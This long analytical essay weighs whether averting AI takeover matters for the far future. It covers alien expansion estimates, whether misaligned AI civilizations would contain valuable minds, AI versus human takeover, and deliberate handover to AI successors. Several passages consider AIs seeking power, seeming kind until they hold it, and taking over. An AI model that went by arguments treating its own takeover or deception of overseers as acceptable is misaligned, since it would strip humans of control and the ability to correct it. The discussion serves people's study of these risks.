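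Riché also argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should act as if copies count, since far more is at stake if copies do count. He concedes that this argument is not fully rigorous. It assumes we can measure the stakes under both theories on a common scale. A causal decision theorist has no reason to accept a scale on which copies she cannot affect outweigh everything she can affect.

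The answer depends on ethics as well as decision theory. According to Cook, a total utilitarian who counts copies should act as if there were about 40 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the reachable universe. An average utilitarian, who cares about the average level of well-being, should act as if we are probably alone. A civilization from Earth has little influence on that average in a universe where others hold most of the resources, so the average utilitarian gives more weight to universes where we are alone.

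### Testing the assumptions

Both models assume that civilizations which expand spread in every direction and keep whatever they reach first. Most civilizations might never leave home, but this would lower s less than one might expect. If only one civilization in a thousand expands, an empty sky is compatible with a thousand times as many civilizations, and SIA gives more weight to universes that have them. The number of expanding civilizations therefore comes out about the same, but humanity is less likely to be one of them. In Cook's simulated universe that best fits the evidence under SIA, only 2.5 percent of civilizations like ours expand. If expansion were practically impossible for everyone, s would be zero, but humans would also have no share of distant galaxies to lose.

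Averting AI takeover would matter more if expanding civilizations left much of space unused. An alien power might ignore galaxies too distant to send anything back, or leave most of the stars alone in the galaxies it settled. The models count every galaxy that aliens reach as fully used, so s would fall in proportion to whatever they left unused. War could also waste resources. Cook considered a case in which all the civilizations within reach of one another fight for everything. If such a war is likely enough, even a total utilitarian should act as if there were no neighbors, because there would be so much less to gain in crowded universes.

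The recent paper *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines could expand without producing the visible changes that Hanson and colleagues expect. The absence of a visible frontier would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies, cited by Cook, found no civilization using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight, but it could have missed less conspicuous industry. Quiet expansion allows for more aliens than models of visible expansion do, so it tends to raise s. It affects Finnveden's figure only slightly, because he relied on the absence of aliens from our own galaxy and ignored what we might see elsewhere. His premise would be false only if quiet machines were already in our galaxy without our noticing.

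Resources that run out before aliens arrive would lower s. Riché thinks the delay could be any length up to 40 billion years, or even longer. He gives a 50 percent chance that the most important resources are dark energy, dark matter or loose hydrogen and helium, which decay slowly or not at all, and a 20 percent chance that another species from Earth would take over without much delay. In the remaining 30 percent of cases he expects a loss of about a fifth, so he reduces s by 6 percent (30 percent of a fifth), from 84 to 79. He acknowledges that this is a guess. The loss could be much larger if stars turn out to be the only useful source of energy, because short-lived stars like the Sun hold a good part of the total stellar mass.

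The possibility that another species on Earth would develop technology after us deserves more attention than a correction for decay, because it would raise s even in a universe without aliens and even for a causal decision theorist. Whether Earth will stay habitable for long enough depends on which evolutionary steps were hard. If the step from intelligent animals to technology was easy, a pathogen that killed only humans would just cause a delay. If it was a hard step in Carter's sense, it would normally take far longer than the time remaining, so it would be unlikely to happen again. Nobody knows which is true. If a disaster killed most complex life, more steps would have to be repeated, and recovery would be even less likely.

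The largest theoretical gap is how to treat an infinite universe. If the universe is infinite, both the crowded and the sparse hypotheses imply infinitely many copies of us, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to imply more copies than the other. Finnveden knew of no theory that handles this well, and used the results for very large finite universes, hoping that someone would eventually justify doing so.

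### Whether the figures are too speculative to use

An astrobiologist who commented on Riché's series thought it unwise to direct what might be millions of dollars based on such estimates. The astrobiologist argued that too little is known about the origin of life and the development of minds, and that producing a number does not make us more certain. Another commenter replied that distrusting a best guess doesn't justify treating the contribution of aliens as zero.

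The reply is right about s. Leaving aliens out of the calculation means setting s to zero, a strong claim about the universe that few of these models support. But the objection does give a reason not to treat 84 percent as a measurement. Cook never published that figure. Riché got it by measuring areas in pixels on one of Cook's graphs, and his estimate by eye from the same graph was 82 percent. The important disagreement is between these figures and the far lower ones for people who reject SIA and give no weight to their copies, and better telescopes are unlikely to resolve it. It makes more sense to work through a high and a low value of s separately than to average them into one that neither side believes.

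## Would a civilization run by misaligned AI contain lives that matter?

If a misaligned AI would expand just as humans would, the value of averting takeover depends on the gap between h and a, the value that humans and the AI would each produce per unit of resources. Even if the rulers of an AI civilization care only about paperclips, the minds that make up the civilization or work for it might have good lives. Similarly, the owner of a watch factory wants watches, but the people who work there have lives that go well or badly. Many people assume that a is close to zero because they picture an AI that covers the galaxies with something pointless, which leaves out the lives of these minds.

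Write b for this by-product value, per unit of resources, and p for the value that a civilization creates on purpose. Then

h − a = (b under humans − b under AI) + (p under humans − p under AI)

The first bracket depends on what kinds of minds do the work and how they live, and the second depends on what the rulers want. Happy workers in the AI's civilization would not by themselves make takeover harmless, because a human-controlled civilization might have just as many happy workers.

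### Barnett's argument

Barnett argued in 2024 that total utilitarians have no clear reason to expect less value from misaligned AI. He first distinguished an AI's goal from its experience of pursuing that goal. A person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is not much nobler in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but getting the watch gives the buyer pleasure. It is logically possible for a civilization of paperclip makers to enjoy every new paperclip, and such a civilization would contain a great deal of pleasure.

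That makes conscious paperclip makers possible. To argue that they are likely, Barnett first appealed to evolution. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, meaning that they have experiences. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, some 530 million years ago, and octopus and human brains share almost no structures inherited from it. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it is probably not a rare accident.

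Barnett then pointed out that the leading theories of consciousness do not require biology. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. In Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model, many streams of interpretation run in parallel, with no central place where they come together. A computer could in principle do either. Barnett thought that AIs that learned to act in complex physical environments would face much the same pressures as animals did, and might become conscious for the same reasons.

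Barnett saw little reason to expect aligned AIs to be conscious and misaligned ones not to be, since both would probably learn from much the same human data. The economics would be similar too. Whoever is in charge, whether most workers are conscious will depend on whether conscious minds do the job more cheaply.

This last step narrows the gap between h and a the most, and it can hold even if Barnett is wrong about octopuses. If highly capable AIs have no experiences, the AI workers in both futures add nothing, and the by-products still cancel out. The one large exception is if no machine of any kind can be conscious. A human-controlled civilization could then still contain biological people (ten billion around each star, on Bostrom's smaller figure), while the AI's civilization would probably contain nobody.

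The similarity in training is a weaker reason than the similarity in costs because it may not last. Both civilizations would redesign their workers many times over billions of years. If consciousness depends on a design detail that doesn't help the workers do their jobs, a civilization that valued experience could deliberately preserve that detail, while one that didn't might remove it without noticing.

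### Optimization without experience

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, expects a misaligned AI to leave a "valueless wasteland". He thinks human consciousness is a fairly accidental product of our evolutionary history, and that a system could be extremely good at steering the world without being conscious.

His example is an imaginary time machine that carries out a random sequence of actions and checks whether a specified outcome occurs. If not, it resets time and tries another. The machine never plans, learns or thinks. But if the specified outcome is a universe full of paperclips, it will keep resetting until some sequence happens to produce self-replicating probes, factories, and defenses against anyone who might interfere. An observer who saw only the final attempt would see what looked like the work of a brilliant and determined schemer.

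Soares concedes that nobody could build such a time machine. The example establishes that steering the world toward a goal does not logically require experience, but we learn less from it about AIs that someone could build. The time machine succeeds because it has unlimited attempts. A real AI would have to model the world, compare plans and learn from its mistakes, and these activities might bring experience with them. The example also puts the optimizer outside the civilization it creates, while any by-product value would lie in whatever runs the probes and factories. The time machine would accept the first sequence that yielded enough paperclips, whether or not the minds running the factories felt anything.

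Soares's other argument applies more directly to the octopus. Suppose that moral worth depended on silently saying "I sneezed" to oneself after sneezing. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as humans, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they also say the words, because whatever produces the words comes later and has a separate origin. Consciousness might be a similar addition to intelligent behavior. Soares adds that people attribute minds far too readily, even to stick figures in comic strips, so their sense that a clever creature must feel something is poor evidence that it does.

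An alignment researcher who debated Barnett online gave a more specific reason to doubt that evolution is a good guide to AI. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and pleasure and pain may exist because they help it do so. Developers mostly train current AI systems by gradient descent, which measures a network's error and adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce it. The network does not receive the measured error as an input, so it is hard to see how it could feel that error as pain. The researcher was less sure about systems that learn from their instructions while they work, with no change to the network. The researcher gave about a 20 percent chance that something along these lines is right, but called the number very made-up.

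Even if the researcher is right, the argument lowers b in both futures, because it applies to aligned and misaligned systems alike. It widens the gap between the two futures only if humans would use a different kind of worker or fill more of space with minds like their own.

Preference utilitarians hold that it is good for a being to get what it wants, and some of them would count an AI's satisfied preferences even if it felt nothing. Barnett noted that a civilization of misaligned AIs would rate well on such a view because their preferences would probably be satisfied. The time machine is an awkward case for this view because it reliably brings about an outcome, yet it would be strange to say that anyone's life goes better when it succeeds. A preference utilitarian therefore has to explain what a system needs to have preferences that count. If it needs experience, the uncertainty about whether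 AIs would be conscious matters again.

### One optimizer or many minds

Barnett wrote of an AI "civilization," but one of his readers suggested that many people who expect disaster would reject that word because, in the reader's account, they think of intelligence as a bare ability to optimize. The reader traced this idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this model, joy, curiosity and friendship are things humans use their intelligence to get, not parts of intelligence itself. An AI could optimize without having any of them, and its future would be both empty and uniform, since pure optimization leaves little room for variety. Someone who accepts this model can grant that consciousness evolved several times and still see no reason to expect it in the optimizing part of a mind.

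The reader thought that the model was probably wrong, and that AIs would be conscious and varied and would form a civilization after all. Such AIs would probably feel things while they worked, not only while they enjoyed the results. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, an essay on how to respond to the prospect of AI control, uses its title phrase to cover very different scenarios, including rule by advanced machine learning software and scenarios that involve brain emulations, which are computer models of how a brain works. If any machine can be conscious, a detailed emulation of a human brain is the best candidate.

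A civilization spread across several galaxies would also probably contain many minds. Signals between galaxies take millions of years, so a single AI could not direct a factory in another galaxy from moment to moment. Each region would need something able to make its own decisions. These local minds might still all be identical copies with no conscious experience.

The number of minds matters especially on preference-based views. If one AI wanted paperclips and turned ten trillion stars into them, a preference utilitarian might count that as one satisfied preference, worth perhaps no more than one contented person. If the same stars supported trillions of AIs, each with its own wants, the preference utilitarian would have trillions of lives to count.

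### By-products compared with value made on purpose

Another researcher objected that Barnett was wrong about where most of the future's value would come from. Any happiness in a mind designed for factory work would be incidental, so someone who designed minds to be happy could create far more happiness with the same computer. Most of the value would then come from the resources people used to create good lives deliberately, even if those were only a small share of the total.

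How far this is true depends on what share of resources is spent deliberately on creating value, and how many times more value those resources yield than the same amount spent on ordinary activity. Suppose a human-controlled civilization spends 1 percent of its resources on making good lives, the AI spends nothing on this, and ordinary activity in both cases produces one unit of value per unit of resources.

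| How many times more value deliberate use yields | h | a | a as a share of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 1 | 9% |

If deliberate use is only ten times as productive, the AI's civilization is nearly as good as the human one, even though its rulers do nothing for anyone's sake. If it is a thousand times as productive, by-products hardly matter. An advantage that large is plausible because a worker's mind has to use most of its computation for the work. But the objection also requires humans to devote a larger share to deliberate use than the AI would. If both devoted 1 percent and used it equally well, h and a would be equal in every row.

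Barnett did not accept that the important distinction is between altruistic and ordinary spending. He argued that an AI that gave itself an intensely happy experience for selfish reasons would create as much value as one that gave the same experience to somebody else. The researcher replied that selfish beings who did not care to create others would be very few for the space they controlled. By Bostrom's figures, if ten billion people divided the ten trillion stars of the Virgo Supercluster equally, each would own a thousand. Those stars could run 10²⁸ simulated people, but an owner who used them all for personal enjoyment would still be only one happy person.

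Barnett thought that this could count against alignment. Aligned AI might make a small human population very rich, whereas misaligned AIs might be far more numerous and each consume far less, which a total utilitarian would prefer. The researcher doubted that there would be more AIs or that they would want good experiences for themselves, because current training methods seem more likely to give them preferences about what happens in the world than about their own experiences. The size of b depends heavily on how such AIs would divide their resources, and neither side had much evidence about that.

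### How humans and AIs would treat working minds

The table assumes that working lives are good, but they might not be. They could make up most of the experience in either future, because production enables further production while consumption only uses things up. The reader who questioned the optimization model also raised this worry and suggested that very intelligent workers might have little need for pain but could still find fear and stress useful.

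Humans might not treat such workers better than a misaligned AI would, because the work of making an AI safe could itself involve mistreating it, as Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company stages false escapes to find out whether she would turn on humanity. When it dislikes her choices, it erases her memory and alters her mind, and it induces fear whenever she has forbidden thoughts. The company tests her for about ten billion subjective years, spread over many copies, before releasing her for general use.

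Bradley and Saad argue that the company wrongs Emma in ten ways: by creating her for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labor, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They claim that aligning any AI that might have morally important interests could easily involve these wrongs, and that developers would have to avoid or justify all of them. They do not predict that a typical AI will have a life like Emma's.

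Only some of these wrongs clearly reduce total well-being. The company finds that Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. She is deceived, but she may be in a good mood, which a simple total utilitarian would count in her favor. Bradley and Saad deny that pleasure can cancel such wrongs. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who observes that having once supported a colleague's pay raise does not entitle you to steal $1,000 from her. They also doubt that companies would provide the pleasure. Most people buy cheaper meat rather than meat from animals that had good lives, and buyers of AI labor might also choose the cheaper option.

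At Bostrom's rate of 10²⁵ simulated people per star, a single star could run ten billion years of human-speed experience in about 30 billionths of a second. Even a horrifying period of testing like the one in Emma's story would therefore be a negligible part of the future's total experience if it happened only once. Its importance for the far future depends on whether the same methods continue in the permanent workforce, with new minds going through them for as long as there is work to do.

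A misaligned AI in power would also need workers who pursued its goals and did not rebel, and it could deceive, monitor and delete them for the same reasons. It might need less coercion if it could use copies of itself or design workers who wanted the job from the start. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma's makers could design her that way, because they can't write her values in directly and have to instill them through long training. A civilization able to settle galaxies might have overcome that limitation, whether humans or AIs were in charge. Humans might also fear their AI workers for much longer than an AI ruler would fear its own.

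One advantage of human control is that some people already care how AIs fare and could press for laws to protect them. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 survey by Anthis and colleagues in which younger people were more concerned about suffering in language models. But in Emma's world the public mostly ignores or denies her consciousness, as people have often done with animals. A misaligned AI might have no such concern, or might have some if it were conscious itself and saw its workers as beings like it.

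Concerned humans might also decide not to build conscious workers. Bradley and Saad call this the most obvious way to avoid the conflict between safety and decent treatment, though they think it may be unrealistic. A human future without these workers would be better than an AI future that used them if the workers would have suffered. But if they would have enjoyed their lives, a total utilitarian would count their absence as a loss and therefore a point in favor of the AI future.

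## Would humans aim at better things than a misaligned AI would?

The second bracket in the formula for h − a compares what each civilization creates on purpose. Humans do better if more of their resources go to people who want to fill space with good lives, or if those people have a better idea of what a good life is. A total utilitarian can't take either for granted, because few humans are total utilitarians.

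Barnett cited 2019 figures on American household spending, in which the median household gave only 3.1 percent to charity and other voluntary gifts. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, yet they still spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. Aligned AI would make humans richer again, and Barnett expected them to keep spending this way. If they sent probes to other stars, he expected them to do it for the return on their investment, not from any duty to create happy beings.

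When people bring other conscious beings into existence, they usually mean to use them. Farmers raise animals for meat, and many customers keep eating it even though they dislike the suffering it causes. Some common values also conflict directly with utilitarian aims. Most people would rather preserve a wild habitat than intervene to help the animals in it. They would probably object to datacenters on protected land even if the computers ran immense numbers of happy minds, whereas an AI less attached to wilderness might build them.

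Barnett saw little reason to expect a misaligned AI to aim at worse things than humans would. He expected even misaligned AIs to absorb human ideas about what is valuable and form preferences somewhat like ours, because they would learn from human data. If they were conscious, some might care about conscious experience for its own sake. He thought they could even be more utilitarian than humans, who are not very utilitarian themselves. Barnett granted that an AI can learn a moral concept without caring about it. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because someone can understand honesty well and use that understanding to defraud people.

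### Who would want the distant galaxies?

How people spend their money today may be a poor guide to what they would do with a galaxy. One of Barnett's critics guessed that, a million years from now, vastly richer people would run out of selfish wants and devote most of their remaining resources to moral aims, which can always absorb more. Barnett replied that nobody knows whether selfish wants can be satisfied, and that people today do not obviously give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did. But that rise in income is tiny compared with going from owning a house to owning a thousand stars, so the historical record is weak evidence either way about what people would do with that much wealth.

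The researcher who thought deliberate value would far exceed by-products added that trade could magnify the influence of an altruistic minority. Suppose people with 10 percent of all resources think hard about morality and want to use enormous amounts of computation to create good lives. The owners of the other 90 percent mostly want status. Status depends on having what others lack, so they compete for land on Earth and for the most beautiful stars. The altruists can sell them these things at very high prices and buy ordinary stars cheaply, until the altruists own most of the computation in the universe.

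Trade could change h enormously. In the previous section's example, deliberate use yields a hundred times as much value as ordinary activity. If humans devote 1 percent of their resources to deliberate use, h is about 2. If trade raises that share to 50 percent, h is about 50.

The altruists can make these trades only if they own something to sell and the stars are for sale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe several ways the division of space could go wrong. If the first to arrive could keep whatever they claimed, most of space might end up with the few people most willing to grab it. If space were divided equally and little trade followed, many galaxies would belong to people who had no use for them. And some environmentalists might want ordinary stars as much as the altruists do, to keep them as a permanent nature preserve.

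Trade would also work among AIs. If a tenth of the AIs in a misaligned civilization cared about creating good lives, they could buy stars cheaply from the rest. The researcher therefore thought that selfishness roughly cancels out, and that we should compare the thoughtful, altruistic part of each civilization. Barnett asked why we should expect that part to be larger among humans.

### Would AIs inherit the right values?

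The researcher's answer relied on reflection, in which agents revise their values as they learn and think more. Human preferences might change far more over the next ten million years than they did over the last two thousand, especially with help from much smarter advisers. The researcher expected humans who thought carefully for that long to largely converge on broadly utilitarian views like the researcher's own. Current training methods, by contrast, seemed likely to give AIs messy and oddly specific values. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might have a different idea of which ones were best, and the researcher thought it could easily produce a hundredth as much good from each unit of computation.

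Another alignment researcher made the case for human control with a toy model. It assumes that human moral concepts could express a million value systems, and that humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If each gets an equal say, a human-controlled future gives your values a weight of one in a thousand. If a misaligned AI instead holds S of the million, chosen at random, the chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000, and its weight is then 1/S. The expected weight of your values is therefore one in a million, whatever S is. In this model, human control gives your values a thousand times more expected weight than AI control does, even though most humans disagree with you.

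Barnett objected that the same reasoning should make us dread the next generation of humans. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, so if it is as fragile as the model implies, our descendants could easily lose it. The second researcher found this somewhat worrying, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with misaligned AIs because the humans would share more of the same background. People may also soon be able to choose the values they pass on more deliberately than they have through culture so far.

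Barnett disputed the toy model's assumption that an AI's values are a fresh random draw. He thought creating lots of good experiences was a fairly simple goal, and that simple ideas tend to occur to many kinds of mind. Aliens might build pyramids, for instance, because a pyramid is an easy shape to think of. Humans care little about utilitarian goals, and he took this as a sign that our level of concern is not unusually high and that other minds could easily match it. The second researcher replied that it matters why any humans are utilitarians. If it is mainly because we feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, an AI that lacked these would probably not share the goal, however simple it was. Barnett thought AIs probably would have feelings, and would at least be good at modeling the feelings of others. He doubted that a mind must share those feelings to become a utilitarian.

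Neither of them could settle this question by argument, but its importance depends partly on the dispute about trade. If humans would devote only 1 percent of their resources to creating good lives, a total utilitarian should prefer an AI with a 2 percent chance of devoting everything to that purpose. If trade and reflection would raise the human share to 50 percent, the AI would need a more than 50 percent chance. Barnett's case therefore depends heavily on humans continuing to behave much as they do now.

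### What a takeover reveals about the AI

AIs that take over would not be typical AIs. Their makers presumably tried to give them some restraint about seizing power, and failed. A takeover is therefore evidence that their training went wrong, and it may have gone wrong in other ways too.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does. Our ancestors benefited from being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward AI systems for being kind and helpful, or at least for appearing so, and can watch them much more closely than any society watches its members. But we know far less about what AIs will value, so their values are more likely to be very strange. If only agents with unusually bad values seize power, this selection effect could make the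 AIs that do so worse than the humans who do so, even though the average AI is better.

But Davidson then argues that an agent's willingness to seize power depends mainly on how much it respects laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its goals for the distant future. A perfectly benevolent agent without this respect would also want to rule the world, because it could do more good that way. So a takeover is strong evidence that the AI lacks this respect, but only moderate evidence that its goals are bad.

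How likely an AI that takes over is to have good goals depends on whether failures to instill restraint and failures to instill good goals tend to occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that training gives AIs good goals half the time. If restraint fails in 10 percent of AIs regardless of their goals, half of the AIs that take over still have good goals. But if restraint fails in 4 percent of AIs with good goals and 16 percent of those with bad ones, only one in five AIs that take over has good goals. Davidson notes that restraint might be hard to instill for special reasons that don't apply to good goals, which would favor the first case. The second case would be closer to the truth if developers used similar methods to instill both and those methods failed outright.

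A similar selection effect applies to humans. Human control of the future includes cases where one person or a small group uses obedient AI systems to seize the world, and Davidson expects such people to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They might be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with merely alien goals would not be. He also worries that a human ruler would make more serious mistakes than a highly intelligent AI, although a human who listened to AI advice could avoid them. A ruler with secure power and plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat people, which makes a human takeover look slightly less bad. Overall, he leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

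Even if he is right, an AI takeover could still be much worse than a future in which many people share power. His argument lowers h according to how likely a human takeover is. If one human-controlled future in ten belonged to a tyrant who did nothing good with it, h would be a tenth lower than without that risk. How people avert AI takeover affects that risk, because AIs that obey any order from their owners would be less likely to seize power for themselves but more useful to a would-be dictator.

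### Which AIs would make good successors?

In a 2018 essay, Christiano thought that some misaligned AIs might use the universe well, and he wanted to know which ones. He first separated two questions that compassionate people tend to confuse: whether an AI deserves moral concern because it can suffer or flourish, and whether it wants good things. The second matters far more for the long-term future. We could owe an AI decent treatment and still have excellent reasons not to let it decide how the universe is used.

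Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Optimists imagine AIs spreading through the galaxies and making their own kind of art, but we could equally well imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading and maximizing its own kind of profit. Christiano did not think either comparison was accurate or could settle the matter. He also warned that companies will be able to design AIs to arouse sympathy, so an AI with PepsiCo's goals might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who objected to its taking over would seem monstrous.

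He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. This standard is demanding because, if extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth at least 90 percent as much as an aligned AI.

To show that some unaligned AI could meet it, he proposed a deliberately far-fetched way to build one. We would simulate something like the early Earth on a computer, running or restarting the simulation until evolution produced an intelligent species. When its civilization was slightly less advanced than ours, we would show its members the real world and hand it over to them. They would be better placed than we are to build an aligned AI of their own, because they would already run on computers and no AI would think much faster than they did.

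If every civilization in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and receive one in somebody else's simulation. Christiano thought this would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent chance of extinction. Selfish civilizations could cheat by accepting a new world without giving up their old one. But the simulators could test a species first, and free only those that would do the same for others. This gives even a selfish civilization a reason to behave well, because it might be inside such a test itself.

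One reader of the essay pointed out that testing the simulated species for generosity isn't enough. If it would hand its world to anyone, freeing it is no better than freeing a random species, so it must also be a good judge of whom to free, and so must the species it chooses. The same reader thought that predicting the behavior of alien societies this well could be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could also run many experiments on the resulting species, and could recruit some of the aliens to explain the others.

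The thought experiment works because the simulated species has a history like ours. Christiano found the argument for generosity extremely compelling if an AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we do, but he thought a real AI almost certainly would not. The usual reason to expect the worst of other AIs is that human values are complex and fragile. People care about many things, and a future that left out just one of them, such as variety or conscious experience, might lose nearly all its value. Another reader of the essay concluded that an AI with randomly generated values would not be a good successor. This reader thought any good successor would have to come from a process that approximately copied ours, such as a rerun of evolution or an attempt at alignment that almost worked.

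This reply is strong if the AI has random values, but weaker if it learned from billions of pages of human writing and then went through training meant to make it kind. Davidson thinks that humans and AIs will use much the same concepts, so even an AI that took over would probably care about things that people recognize. Someone who thinks values are fragile can answer that people would also recognize a goal like increasing PepsiCo's profits, so being recognizable doesn't make a goal good.

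Christiano was very unsure how good an unaligned future would be, but he still strongly preferred an aligned AI. His main reason was option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. People with an aligned AI can keep thinking about what to do with the universe, and can still create a worthy successor later if they decide they want one. After a takeover, they have no further say. He saw a good unaligned successor as a fallback in case alignment turned out to be too hard.

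### How easily humans could miss most of the value

Fragile values are also a problem for humans, who might keep control and still do the wrong thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which a hundred billion people live very happy lives and do almost anything they like. There is no war, animals and digital minds suffer little, and nature on Earth has been restored. They argue that even this future could fall far short of what was possible.

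A future run by humans might be too small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a single flourishing solar system, but the people in the solar system might never notice that anything was missing. Humans might also choose the wrong population size. On a total view, the best future might contain immense numbers of people whose lives are only modestly good. Critical-level views, which hold that a new life adds value only if it is better than some threshold, could count the same future as a disaster. Or people might fill space with blissful minds that had no knowledge, friendship or freedom, which would be wonderful if only experience matters but nearly worthless if those other things do.

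Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many such factors, so that a low score on any one makes the whole value low. If there are five factors, each at 80 percent of its maximum, the future achieves about a third of its potential value. If four are at 100 percent and one is at 1 percent, it achieves a hundredth. They point out that serious moral error has been normal throughout history, and that according to most moral views, from conservative religion to environmentalism, something is gravely wrong with the present world.

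Their measure of value makes this conclusion harder to accept. If a near-best future is more than twice as good as the happy world of a hundred billion, we should prefer a coin toss between the near-best future and extinction to the certainty of the happy world. Few people would feel comfortable with that coin toss. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value may be less barren than it sounds, since our own world with all its suffering removed might score no higher.

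Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, uses illustrative numbers to compare reducing the risk of a nearly worthless future with improving the future if humanity avoids that outcome. Suppose that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding it, and that if it does, the future will be a tenth as good as it could be. Eliminating the 20 percent risk would add 2 percent of the best possible value (20 percent of a tenth). Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible if humanity avoids that outcome would add 72 percent (80 percent of the missing nine-tenths), or 36 times as much.

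An AI takeover belongs with the disasters in this sum only if a is close to zero. If an AI's civilization would also be a tenth as good as it could be, preventing the takeover would gain nothing for the far future. But a low h does not make it likely that a is just as high. When nearly all the value lies in a small range of futures, h and a depend mostly on the chance of reaching one of them. If humans had a 10 percent chance and a misaligned AI a 1 percent chance, human control would be ten times as valuable as AI control, though still worse than Bostrom hoped.

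### Handing over on purpose

Some writers think humans should not stay in charge forever and would like the right kind of AI to succeed them. The entrepreneur Dan Faggella calls such an AI a "worthy successor" and contrasts this outcome with an "eternal hominid kingdom". In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most of the important decisions, as long as those AIs are aligned, well tested, good at philosophy and willing to change their values for good reasons.

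The essay is very pessimistic about human judgment. People who decide that eating meat is wrong usually keep eating it, and people who decide they should give away most of their money rarely do. Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to ignore superintelligent advisers in much the same way whenever the advice is strange or inconvenient. The resulting world, which nobody had designed to be good, would have perhaps less than a tenth of the value of a sensible compromise among moral views. That compromise might have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, if there is an objective fact about which world is best. To make a handover more acceptable, humans could keep the Solar System and leave the distant stars to the AIs.

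People who ignored an AI's moral advice seem unlikely to give it the power to act on that advice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the future to younger generations whose values differ from theirs, and that AIs' greater competence would give people a strong incentive to rely on them. Digital minds with political rights might also come to outnumber human voters. These pressures could lead to a handover, but they would favor a competent and popular AI just as much if it were a poor philosopher.

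None of this supports letting a misaligned AI take over, which Bentham's Bulldog says would be extremely bad. A deliberate handover counts as human control, so any good it does adds to h. If such a handover is the most likely route to a very good future, the main long-term benefit of averting takeover is that humans keep the chance to choose a handover. The researcher who debated Barnett had made a similar point. If humans and misaligned AIs would both waste most of the universe, as Barnett's picture of human spending implied, the obvious remedy is to persuade humanity to give most distant resources to a carefully built successor with broadly reasonable moral views, which it can do only while it is still in charge.

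### What today's AI models seem to value

Current AI models provide some evidence about how good a misaligned AI's aims would be. In January 2025, Davidson judged them nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than humans, and in June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog wrote that they were already friendlier and more reflective than people. If systems like these took over and kept the same values, the outcome might be far better than a universe of paperclips.

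Both judgments are about how models behave while their makers are trying to make them behave well, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason to seem kind until it had that power. Davidson also expects future systems to spend much more of their training on tasks such as programming and research, where they are scored automatically on success and not on kindness. An AI could learn from this to value making steady progress, using resources efficiently and avoiding anything unnecessary for the task. He thinks such an AI might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects it would create a good deal of value if it kept some of its training in kindness. He suggests training programming systems in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, so that they learn to treat people well while they learn the job.

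Bentham's Bulldog would not let any current model run a country, partly because today's models lack consistent preferences over time. A model may give a humane answer about the far future one day and a different answer the next, and neither is good evidence of what a more capable system with settled goals would do with a galaxy.

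## Would aliens use the resources better than a misaligned AI?

The value x that aliens produce per unit of resources matters when we compare AI takeover with extinction, or when an AI might take over but not expand into space.

### Minds made by evolution

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022), Soares argues that a misaligned AI would do far worse with the universe than a randomly chosen alien species. His main reason is that aliens would get their values from a process like the one that gave us ours. Natural selection favors creatures that leave descendants. It gave humans many separate desires that used to help them do so, such as for food, friendship, play and the welfare of their children, rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Soares expects evolution on other planets to produce a different set of desires, some of which would probably resemble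 ours.

AI developers instead reward a system for doing well at tasks that seem to require intelligence, and Soares thinks the fragments of that goal are much less likely to include anything we care about. Evolution also has to work through a genome far too small to specify a brain in detail, whereas training adjusts a neural network's connections directly. And aliens have probably had to live in societies while developing advanced technology.

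Soares thinks human concern for strangers came from a particular mix of circumstances. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families. They weren't clever enough to work out exactly how each favor would affect their number of descendants, so they came to care about others more generally. Humans then built a civilization too quickly for natural selection to narrow that concern again. Soares doesn't know how often this happens elsewhere. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly.

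Developers might try to imitate evolution by raising many AIs together and rewarding them for multiplying. Soares expects this to achieve almost nothing, because AIs are built very differently from brains and the developers would get many details of the environment wrong.

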